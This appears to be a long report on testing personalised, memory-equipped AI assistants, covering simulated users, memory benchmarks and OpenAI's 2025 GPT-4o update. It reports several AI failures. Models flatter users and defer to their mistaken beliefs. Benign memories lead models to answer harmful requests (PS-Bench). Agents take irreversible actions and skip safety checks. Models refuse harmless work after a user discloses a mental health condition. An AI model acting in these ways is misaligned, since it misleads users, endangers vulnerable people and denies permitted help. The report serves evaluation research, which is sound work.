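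Simulated users can represent some groups less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent being tested succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7. A developer who relies on simulated customers could therefore miss a fault that mainly affects one group of users.

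In sycophancy tests, simulated users also need to react to disagreement as people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had several models write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's own view.

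| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna objected just as often when the assistant had agreed with it as when the assistant had disagreed. It mostly reacted to whether the assistant was factually right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A sycophancy test with this simulator would mainly check whether a model gives in when it is wrong, because the simulator would push back much less when the model is right. The other simulators came closer to the human pattern, although Opus objected far too often. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, compared with roughly 1,800 for the two GPT models.

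Models trained specifically to imitate users sound more natural, but even the best one in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation only 46.2% of the time. However, 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, compared with $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so testers can afford to discard the invalid ones.

All these comparisons between simulated users and real people cover single conversations or shopping sessions. Over months, a simulator's small errors could add up, because each unrealistic message can leave an unrealistic memory for the next session. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For a product with memory, some of those people would have to keep using it for weeks.

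### Trials with employees and the public

Employees can try an unreleased assistant with their own mail, calendars and habits, which are as messy as anyone else's. But employees are adults, they often know how the product works, and there are few of them. Even if 500 employees were a random sample of the public, there would be about a 61% chance that they included nobody from a group that makes up one in 1,000 people.

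Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 paid volunteers and read their chats with the model. They found that the model sometimes made the conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. In that trial, people felt closer to the model with each session, but the control group did too, so personalisation was not the cause. Participants in the memory group did not report revealing more about themselves than the control group did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster, which a survey alone would have missed.

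A staged rollout reaches many more people than testing before release. If a product has 100 million users, a rollout to 1% of them reaches a million people, including about 1,000 from a group that makes up one in 1,000 users. But any bad answers at that stage go to real customers.

### Would safeguards that ignore the user solve the problem?

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to test every kind of user if its safeguards work the same way for everyone. Suppose a filter reads each answer and blocks instructions for making a biological weapon, whether the user is a vegetarian in California or a student in Singapore. Testers can then concentrate on whether the filter recognises dangerous answers, and they don't need a billion runs.

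This argument works well for content that nobody should receive, but it is incomplete even there, because personal information can change how the model words an answer, and a filter may miss unfamiliar wording. Testers can check for this by sending the same harmful requests with and without harmless memories, as in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026). They can also remove the outer safeguards, as OpenAI does in its tests of forbidden content, so that the model has to meet the standard by itself.

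An answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. This is a problem for guardrails, which are models that check other models' answers. If a guardrail doesn't know who is allergic to penicillin, it has to either block it for everyone or allow it for everyone, including patients it could kill. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether guardrails can spot prescriptions that are unsafe for a particular patient. Guardrails trained without patient profiles caught about as many unsafe prescriptions as those trained with them, but only by also blocking many safe ones.

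Developers already use some safeguards that depend on who the user is. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts tighter limits on sexual content and gore for people it believes may be under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* added the company's first dedicated tests of how its models treat teenagers. Such tests check whether a model responds appropriately to teenagers, but the protection also depends on the system recognising that the user is a teenager.

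Guardrails that use a patient's profile also need that profile to be accurate. When researchers removed the patient profiles in *MedGuardBench* or swapped them between patients, guardrails trained to use profiles got worse on every measure, often doing no better than untrained ones, or worse. If an assistant's memory loses the record of a user's allergy, a guardrail that relies on that memory can fail along with the model it is meant to check.

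## Does the model remember correctly, and does it still disagree with its user when it should?

Researchers usually test an assistant's memory by giving it a long record of past conversations and then asking questions about what the user said. LongMemEval and LoCoMo are the two most widely used public tests of this kind, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026). Both mainly check whether a system can find a fact, but a model can find the right fact and still misuse it by bringing it up where it doesn't belong or by agreeing with a mistaken belief the user once expressed.

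### Recalling what the user said

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, wrote 500 questions about invented users. The questions test five abilities:

- recalling a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned
- combining details from several conversations
- noticing that something about the user has changed
- working out when events happened
- recognising that the user never gave the information, and admitting it

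The researchers hid the facts behind each answer in ordinary conversations, where a model playing the user mentions them only in passing. For example, the simulated user reveals that she has bought a car while asking for help with car insurance. Human editors checked these conversations, and the researchers then mixed them with unrelated chats. The standard version has about 50 conversations per question, or 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has 500 conversations and about 1.5 million tokens. GPT-4o grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

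The first scores were low. In August 2024, people typed shortened histories of three to six conversations into ChatGPT, then opened a new chat and asked 97 of the questions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o read the whole shortened history directly, it answered 92% correctly, so most of its errors in ChatGPT came from the memory feature. Wu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the conversations went on. GPT-4o also made many errors on long histories without a memory feature, answering only 61% to 64% of the questions correctly when it read the standard version in full.

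LoCoMo, also from 2024, imitates conversations between two people, not between a user and an assistant. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), two AI agents with invented personalities wrote the dialogues, following a timeline of events in their characters' lives, and human annotators checked that the story stayed consistent. *RecMem* (2026) reports that the set in current use has ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each.

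LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and several other recent studies use only 1,540, leaving out 446 adversarial ones. Some of these have a false premise, such as a question that asks for the name of a speaker's dog when she has never had one. Without the adversarial questions, a system that invents memories loses few points for doing so. LongMemEval includes 30 questions of this kind.

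Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. In August 2026, Zhu and Wu reported 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for their own company's system. In October, *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95% and 90.9% with a model small enough to run on a local computer. Zhu and Wu's system led the next-best one on LongMemEval by 0.73 percentage points, or about four questions out of 500, so the test can hardly distinguish between the best systems at this level.

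The scores also depend heavily on the setup. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which used two cheaper models, the best memory system answered only 58.0% of LongMemEval questions correctly with Qwen-3.5-9B and 65.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher (66.6%) when it read the whole history without a memory system.

*EnSIMem* (2026) lists LoCoMo scores of 82.5% for a model that read the full conversation, and 65.3% and 61.6% for two popular memory systems, Mem0 and Zep. Newer memory systems beat the full-conversation score, but a 16,000-token conversation like LoCoMo's fits easily into a current model's context window. Products that have to remember years of chats, emails and photos have a harder task.

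All of these 2026 scores are for systems built by researchers and start-ups, not for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, so they show only that accurate recall over a history of this size is possible. ChatGPT's August 2024 scores are for a memory feature that OpenAI has since changed.

Even a perfect score would leave much untested. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that the conversation explicitly states every correct answer in LongMemEval, so the test can't show whether a system has understood how the user thinks. The tests also rarely include a memory that the model should ignore. *MemSyco-Bench* sorts the results on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two similar tests by what went wrong. The system answered wrongly after failing to retrieve the evidence in 47% to 66% of all cases, and after retrieving it in only 6% to 14%. A system that used every memory it retrieved would therefore do well on these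 tests.

### Leaving memories out of an answer

An assistant should sometimes ignore what it remembers about a user. If a user asks how much sleep adults need, the answer shouldn't change because the assistant has a note that the user thinks sleep is for the lazy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 cases, each made up of a set of stored memories, ten on average, and a new question from the user.

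In 200 cases, the question is about one part of the user's life and the memories are from another, irrelevant part. The model fails if those memories distort its answer, which the researchers call cross-domain leakage. Another 200 cases test sycophancy. The memories contain the user's beliefs or claims to expertise, the question is neutral, and the model fails if it changes its answer to suit the user. In the last 100 cases, the memories are useful and the model should use them. These cases help identify models that avoid the first two failures only because they ignore everything they have stored.

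The researchers looked for difficult cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote memories and questions, and another model scored how badly three test models misused the memories. A search program then kept producing variations on the cases that caused the worst failures. The researchers tried the most effective cases on three more models, added harmless memories to make the sets of memories more realistic, and had people check every case.

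To run the test, they put the memories into the model's instructions, in a format based on prompts that people had extracted from real assistants. They ran 18 models, including these:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
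| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0% | 96.0% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, but the older results still show why a single score is not enough. GPT-4o had one of the lowest leakage rates, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in more than half of the cases, so it may have leaked less partly because it often ignored memories. Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories almost perfectly but deferred to the user's beliefs in every sycophancy case. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to using memories when they helped and leaving them out when they were irrelevant, but it was still sycophantic in most of the cases designed to elicit sycophancy.

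The failure rates in the first two columns are higher than they would be if each case were scored on a single reply, because each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times and failed the case if any answer was bad. A leakage rate of 53% could come from a model that always fails on 53% of the cases, or from one that gives a bad answer 22% of the time on every case (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53). The rate per reply is therefore between 22% and 53%. For the median sycophancy rate, the same calculation gives a range of 72% to 98%, so a typical model gave in more than half the time even at the low end.

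Two checks suggest that the memories caused many of these failures. Leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level when Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between cases, and sycophancy fell substantially when they removed the memories. Six human judges ranked eight of the models in nearly the same order as the automatic grader. But the rates are not estimates of how often an assistant misuses memories in everyday use, because the search favoured cases that made models fail.

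One remedy is to show the model only memories that resemble the question. As the researchers made this filter stricter, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the filter also removed nearly all the memories the model needed, and failures on the helpful cases rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and failures on the helpful cases rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed. A relevance filter lets through a stored belief about sleep when the question is about sleep, so the model still has to recognise that the belief is not evidence.

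### How OpenAI released an update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after it passed the company's checks. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

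OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave much more detail about training and testing.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. During training, OpenAI scores a model's practice answers using several reward signals, and the model learns to give answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with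 them, so the new signal probably made the model more likely to agree with users.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

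OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different groups. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. These results were favourable too. But OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so a test that relied partly on the same ratings was poorly suited to showing that they were misleading.

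The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model in what it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They were not looking for sycophancy specifically, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. No test at that stage measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI went with its good quantitative results despite the testers' concerns.

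OpenAI wrote that it had seen a model's memory of its user worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It gave no figures and described no experiment, so the strength of the connection is unclear.

The company then changed its release rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement or indirect measurements and A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

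OpenAI's first account proposed more personalisation as one remedy. The company argued that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, so users should have more control over how the model behaves. This may help users who dislike flattery, but it also gives testers more versions of the assistant to check, including those chosen by users who enjoy flattery.

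### How Meta measures sycophancy

A year later, Meta published results from a sycophancy test of its own. Meta sorts sycophantic replies in two ways at once. The first is by what the model endorses, which may be a factual claim, a moral framing, the user's view of themselves, a plan, or a belief about the AI. The second is by how the model does it:

- It agrees explicitly.
- It omits an objection it should have raised. For example, it might polish a business plan without mentioning that the business would be illegal.
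- It changes its stance. It might give the correct date of an event, then drop it when the user objects.
- It defers to the user without good reason.

Many earlier tests mainly checked whether a model holds its position under direct pressure. Meta also wanted to test for less obvious failures, such as accepting a harmful way of framing an emotional situation.

Meta took some test cases from real conversations in which a model had been sycophantic. It created others by using simulated users to try to draw a model into sycophancy. It also included similar-looking conversations in which the user is right or harmless, so the model should not push back.

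The simplest way to test a new model on a long conversation is to show it an old transcript and ask for the next reply, but a different model wrote the earlier replies. Suppose the first model praised a user's plan to spend his savings on lottery tickets. The new model might have objected at once, but it now has to continue a conversation in which it appears to have already praised the plan.

Meta therefore replays the conversation from the beginning. The new model answers the user's first message, and another model then rewrites the second message to fit that answer while trying to keep the original user's beliefs and intentions. The two models continue this way to the end. The new model thus writes every reply in the conversation, but the result depends on how well the other model imitates the user. Huang compared simulated users with real conversations and found that some simulated users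 object far more often than people do.

Meta reports a sycophancy rate, the share of cases in which the model wrongly agreed with the user or failed to correct them, and an excessive anti-sycophancy rate, the share in which it wrongly pushed back. Without the second rate, a model could get a perfect score by always disagreeing with the user. The table gives results from April 2026 and from Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1.

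| Model | Date | Wrongly agreed | Wrongly pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Instant | April | 62.9% | 8.3% |
| Muse Spark Thinking | April | 57.9% | 10.7% |
| Meta AI Thinking | April | 50.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | April | 47.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low reasoning | April | 51.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | April | 65.6% | 7.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 49.2% | 13.9% |
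| GPT-5.5 | July | 45.5% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 32.4% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | July | 65.6% | 6.7% |

In Thinking mode, the only mode in which Meta tested the product, Meta AI's instructions and guardrails lowered the bare model's score from 57.9% to 50.1%, an improvement of about 8 percentage points. Wrongful pushback rose by less than one point. Meta credits the instructions and guardrails with an improvement of about 13 points because it compares the product with a bare-model score of 62.9%. The April report's overview of results labels that score as Thinking, but its detailed analysis gives it as the score for Instant.

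In most of these results, models that agreed less also wrongly objected more often. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest sycophancy rate in July and the highest rate of wrongful pushback. Whether that combination is an improvement depends on how often users are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A user with a dangerous plan needs the objection, but it could put a user who correctly describes her own allergy at risk. GPT-5.5, however, did better than Muse Spark 1.1 on both measures.

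These rates don't measure how often Meta AI flatters its users in ordinary use, because Meta chose conversations in which a model had already failed and wrote others to provoke failure. If one ordinary conversation in 200 were of this kind and the model flattered the user in 50% of them, the overall rate would be one conversation in 400. The test doesn't establish how common such conversations are, so the actual rate is unknown. Meta adds that the grader counts trivial and serious cases equally, so harmless agreement may inflate the rates.

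For a second, quite different measurement in the July report, Meta used Petri, an automated tool in which one model plays the user, improvises, and can go back and try another approach when the first one fails. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 on dozens of kinds of bad behaviour. For sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.06, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 1.05, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.36.

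These scores are close to perfect partly because the judge rates every conversation for sycophancy, including those meant to test something else. The same model can therefore look almost free of sycophancy on one test and give in to the user half the time on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most sycophantic model on both tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores close to two other models on Petri and far from them on Meta's own test.

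Meta doesn't mention a stored user profile in its account of its sycophancy test, so the model apparently learned about the user only from the conversation. Meta used invented profiles in a separate privacy test, so it could have added them to this one. Without them, the test can show whether a model gives in to what a user says now, but not whether it gives in to something the user said months ago.

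### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

Several experiments have directly tested whether memory makes models more sycophantic, and most found that it does, though by very different amounts. In their study of real conversations, Jain and Park asked models for advice on personal conflicts and had another model judge whether each answer acknowledged that the user had done anything wrong.

When the models had a memory profile drawn from a participant's conversations, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, excessive agreement rose by 25% with the full conversations but did not rise significantly with the profile.

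Jain and Park also tested whether explanations of political topics leaned towards the participant's views. The explanations did so only when the model could infer those views. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred them reasonably accurately for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71%. Better memory could therefore increase this kind of sycophancy simply by helping the model infer its user's views.

An experiment in *Recalling Too Well* helps explain why the form matters. The researchers took 598 questions on science, medicine and moral dilemmas, and for each one generated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view. They then asked a model the question in neutral words, giving it either the whole earlier conversation or only notes made by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows the share of GPT-5.2's answers that were right without any history but changed to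 the user's mistaken view with it.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with notes from Mem0, so the notes did far more harm than the full conversation. Memory systems tend to save what the user believes and drop the assistant's reasons for disagreeing. Mem0 kept an average of 47 tokens from each conversation about a moral dilemma.

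Variations on the experiment support this explanation. When the assistant in the earlier conversation criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. With Mem0, which seems to have kept little of the criticism, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the criticism and admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Mem0's notes apparently recorded that the user had changed their mind, but not that the assistant had corrected them.

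The wording that introduces memories to the model also raised sycophancy, though by less than the notes themselves did. The large increases came only from moral dilemmas, which offered only two answers. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate stayed below 4% with every memory system. The conversations were also artificial. In a rated sample, only 38% of the science and medicine conversations got at least one "very realistic" rating from four raters, compared with 96% of real chats.

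Keeping the whole history does not work reliably for every model. On the factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*, the small model Qwen3-8B gave sycophantic answers 27% of the time without any history and 45% with the full dialogue, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 31%. GPT-5.2 was much more resistant to full conversations in the other study, but the two studies used different questions, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

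A single mistaken memory can be enough. The *MemSyco-Bench* researchers tried adding one to a factual question, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56% to 40%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24% to 52%. The full benchmark goes further and tests five decisions:

- whether to ignore a memory when the question is about an objective fact
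- whether a preference applies to the present task, since a user who likes short answers may still need a detailed report
- whether to follow evidence that contradicts a memory
- which of two conflicting preferences is current
- how to use a valid preference when the user does want a personal answer

Correct memories help models, so developers can't solve the problem by teaching them to distrust memory altogether. *Recalling Too Well* also reports tests with invented users who were right about questions that the model had first answered wrongly. When given notes from these conversations, models switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral dilemmas and about 40% of the science and medicine questions. The models followed both true and false notes, with too little regard for which were true.

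The fixes that worked in that study changed only the memory system. When the system took in the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, or summarised the whole conversation, sycophancy fell substantially and recall of facts was at least as good as before. A developer that changes how its product writes memories therefore needs to repeat its sycophancy tests, even if the model stays the same.

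## Does knowing the user make the model safer or less safe for that user?

Knowing the user can make the model safer or less safe for them. If a user's history shows that they have a nut allergy, are 15 years old or were recently suicidal, the model can avoid answers that would be harmless for most people but dangerous for them. But the history can also make a request that the model should refuse seem innocent. Testers therefore have to check whether the model acts on the warning signs in a history, and whether the rest of the history makes it less cautious.

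### When the model overlooks a danger it knows about

*CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models protect a user who has already told them about a danger. The user begins each conversation with four personal facts, one of which is critical, such as a severe dairy allergy. The critical facts are allergies, phobias, physical limitations and trauma triggers. After three trivia questions, the user asks whether to do something that the critical fact makes risky.

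The test has five scenarios with 337 cases each. The simplest involves only the user. The second, third and fourth add one, two and three other people, respectively, who want to do something that is risky for the user. For example, a user with a severe peanut allergy might have a partner who loves Pad Thai. The fifth adds three people whose preferences have nothing to do with the request. A model passes if it acknowledges the danger and takes it into account, even if it doesn't advise against the activity.

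The ten models passed 75.1% of cases on average when only the user was involved. Adding one person with a conflicting preference reduced that to about 53%, and adding three reduced it to 43.2%. Unrelated preferences lowered the pass rate much less, so most of the drop came from the conflict. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.8% to 31.9%. Llama 3.1 405B did best, scoring between 78.4% and 99.5%, but it also graded the answers, which may have raised its scores.

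Alberts and colleagues then reworded the scenario with two other people and ran it on six of the models:

- When the user asked neutrally, without calling the activity a rare opportunity, the average pass rate rose from 47.8% to 55.3%.
- When the user told the model to be helpful and harmless, it was 51.5%.
- When the user told the model to consider their personal risks, sensitivities and constraints, it was 94.6%.

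The models could nearly always recognise the danger, but they often didn't look for it unless told to. A developer could build that instruction into a product, though it might lead to needless warnings. The test can't detect those because the critical fact matters to every request in it, so a model that mentioned the user's allergy in every answer would score well. *PReMind* (2026) covers this gap for assistants that can see images. It includes risks that only the user's stored memories reveal, and safe requests that should not trigger a warning.

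The ten models are now old, and the conversations were short enough to fit every fact in the model's context. A product with long-term memory has to find the relevant fact first. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this step with 125 cases in which the stored fact has no obvious connection to the later request. In one, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but a system that searches its memory for text resembling the request is unlikely to retrieve the allergy.

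Li and colleagues tested six memory systems with GPT-5-mini by placing each fact in a long series of unrelated conversations, with 38 more sessions after it. When they asked for the facts directly, the best system recalled all of them. When the request only implied the fact, no system took it into account in more than 14.4% of cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 84.0% of cases when the researchers placed the fact in its input, so it could usually identify why the fact mattered.

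Some of the correct answers can't have come from memory. With a simple search of past conversations, which the researchers ran for comparison, the model got 20 of 125 answers right, but the search had found the relevant fact in only 8 cases. The model was therefore right without that fact in at least 12 cases, presumably because it gave a warning it would have given anyone. For example, a routine note that macarons contain almonds can protect an allergic user even when the system has failed to retrieve the allergy.

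The researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate cases because the fact and the request were too alike, so the low scores are not estimates for everyday use. They do show that asking an assistant "What am I allergic to?" is a poor way to check whether it will remember the allergy when it matters. Keeping a profile permanently in the model's input raised the score to 68.8%, but in the PersistBench experiments, models shown more memories also misused more of them.

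The same problem is more serious with medical facts. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a memory system called Letta correctly answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions about five patients. The questions covered risks such as unsuitable drugs, wrong doses and delayed emergency care.

A correct record can also become dangerous as the user's health changes. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways this can happen. An assistant might keep suggesting ibuprofen because it has always worked for the user's migraines, without checking whether the user now has a reason to avoid it. It might also repeat old advice about sleeping pills to someone who is now pregnant.

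### When a harmless history excuses a harmful request

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, from January 2026, describes the opposite failure, which it calls "intent legitimation". In its opening example, a model has true memories of a user's hiking trips, and no one has tampered with them. These memories lead the model to read a harmful request as a question about campfires and answer it in detail.

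The researchers built PS-Bench to measure the effect. They loaded the chat histories of ten invented people from LoCoMo into five memory systems, each combined with five models. They then sent harmful requests from published safety tests, in eight categories that include self-harm, financial crime and abuse. The system retrieved three memories for each request. The stateless baseline used the same instructions. An automatic judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

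Average attack success rose in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7% of the starting rate. The table gives the smallest and largest of these relative increases and two in between, along with the absolute increase for each in percentage points.

| Model and memory system | Without memory | With memory | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 23.13% | 26.79% | 3.66 points | 15.8% |
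| GPT-4o, MemU | 14.50% | 29.33% | 14.83 points | 102.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, A-Mem | 8.63% | 22.23% | 13.60 points | 157.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, LDAgent | 9.00% | 30.93% | 21.93 points | 243.7% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the absolute increase is 30.93 − 9.00 = 21.93 points, and the relative increase is 21.93 ÷ 9.00, or about 244%. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model went from answering 9 to about 31, while GPT-4o-mini went from about 23 to 27. GPT-4o-mini's relative increase was far smaller partly because its starting rate was higher, and with memory the two models ended up only about four points apart. In the middle rows, Qwen3-8B had the larger relative increase and GPT-4o the larger absolute one, so which model worsened more can depend on the measure used.

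The averages include many requests that would mainly harm other people, so the self-harm category matters most for the user's own safety. In that category, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time without memory and 39.8% with A-Mem. GPT-4o's rate rose from 5.0% without memory to between 11.0% and 17.2% with it, depending on the memory system.

Extra text alone could have caused some of the increase, since the baseline had less text. But when the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme and stayed level or fell in the others. Inside Qwen3-8B, harmful requests without memories produced activity similar to that of other harmful requests, but adding memories moved the activity closer to that of harmless ones. Both results suggest that the model misjudges what the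 user intends.

The danger also varied between users. The researchers rewrote the harmful requests as each invented person might phrase them. This made little difference without memory but raised attack success sharply with it. The increase was largest for Deborah, who has lost close family and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, who mostly talks about daily routines, had the lowest attack success rate. With only one character of each kind, this is weak evidence that people who are already vulnerable face a greater risk.

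The memory system also mattered, though no design was safest on every test. Mem0, which stores short, abstract notes, had the smallest increase with four of the five models. But in *Recalling Too Well*, Mem0 made GPT-5.2 more sycophantic on moral dilemmas than the other two systems did.

To counter this, the researchers had the system look for memories that might excuse the request, then add a reminder not to use personal information to justify something unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the attack success rate by an average of 27.4% in relative terms. The rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS and from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, both below the stateless baseline of 23.1%. With A-Mem, it fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, still above the baseline.

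The reminder barely changed how well MemOS and MemU answered ordinary questions about the user's past, but A-Mem's score on LoCoMo fell by almost a fifth. These recall scores don't measure whether the reminder also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

PS-Bench tests single requests to models without tools, and several of those models are old. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found a related problem in newer agents that write their own notes. It compared new sessions with and without notes from earlier, harmless work. In simulated high-stakes tasks, the notes led agents to take irreversible actions without asking the user and to skip safety checks. Filters that look for malicious content would not help, because the notes contain none.

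### When personal details make the model too cautious

Information about the user doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested several models on the 176 tasks of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful projects with tools. Each model did the tasks in three versions. The first had no information about the user, the second began with a short description of an office worker who likes reading and films, and the third added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

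The description generally reduced harmful work and increased refusals, and the disclosure often added slightly to these effects. The effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Adding an instruction designed to stop the model refusing could weaken or cancel them.

AgentHarm also has harmless versions of its tasks, and the extra caution made the agent worse at completing them. The table gives the average scores, which reflect how fully the agent completed each task.

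| Model | No description | Description | Description and mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 14.9 points in total, but 8.8 came from the description of an office worker. Without the version that included only that description, Yildirim would have attributed the whole loss to the mental health disclosure. The remaining 6.1-point loss still suggests that a user who mentions a mental health condition may get less help with ordinary work. GPT-5-mini stayed near 75% in all three versions.

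These results may differ from those of PS-Bench because the two experiments gave the models different kinds of information. A memory system retrieves memories that resemble the request, so they can easily seem to explain it, whereas a liking for films does not explain a request to commit fraud. The theme experiment in PS-Bench supports this explanation, though the studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. *CASTLE*, in which student profiles made all six models safer, also suggests that the effect depends on what the model learns about the user.

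In Meta's AgentHarm tests for Muse Spark, which gave the models no user profile, the models that refused more harmful tasks also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 8.2% of the harmful tasks and refused 20.9% of the harmless ones, while Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of the harmful tasks and refused 6.8% of the harmless ones. A developer that adds user information to such a test needs to measure both compliance with harmful tasks and refusal of harmless ones.

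### How developers test for distress and self-harm

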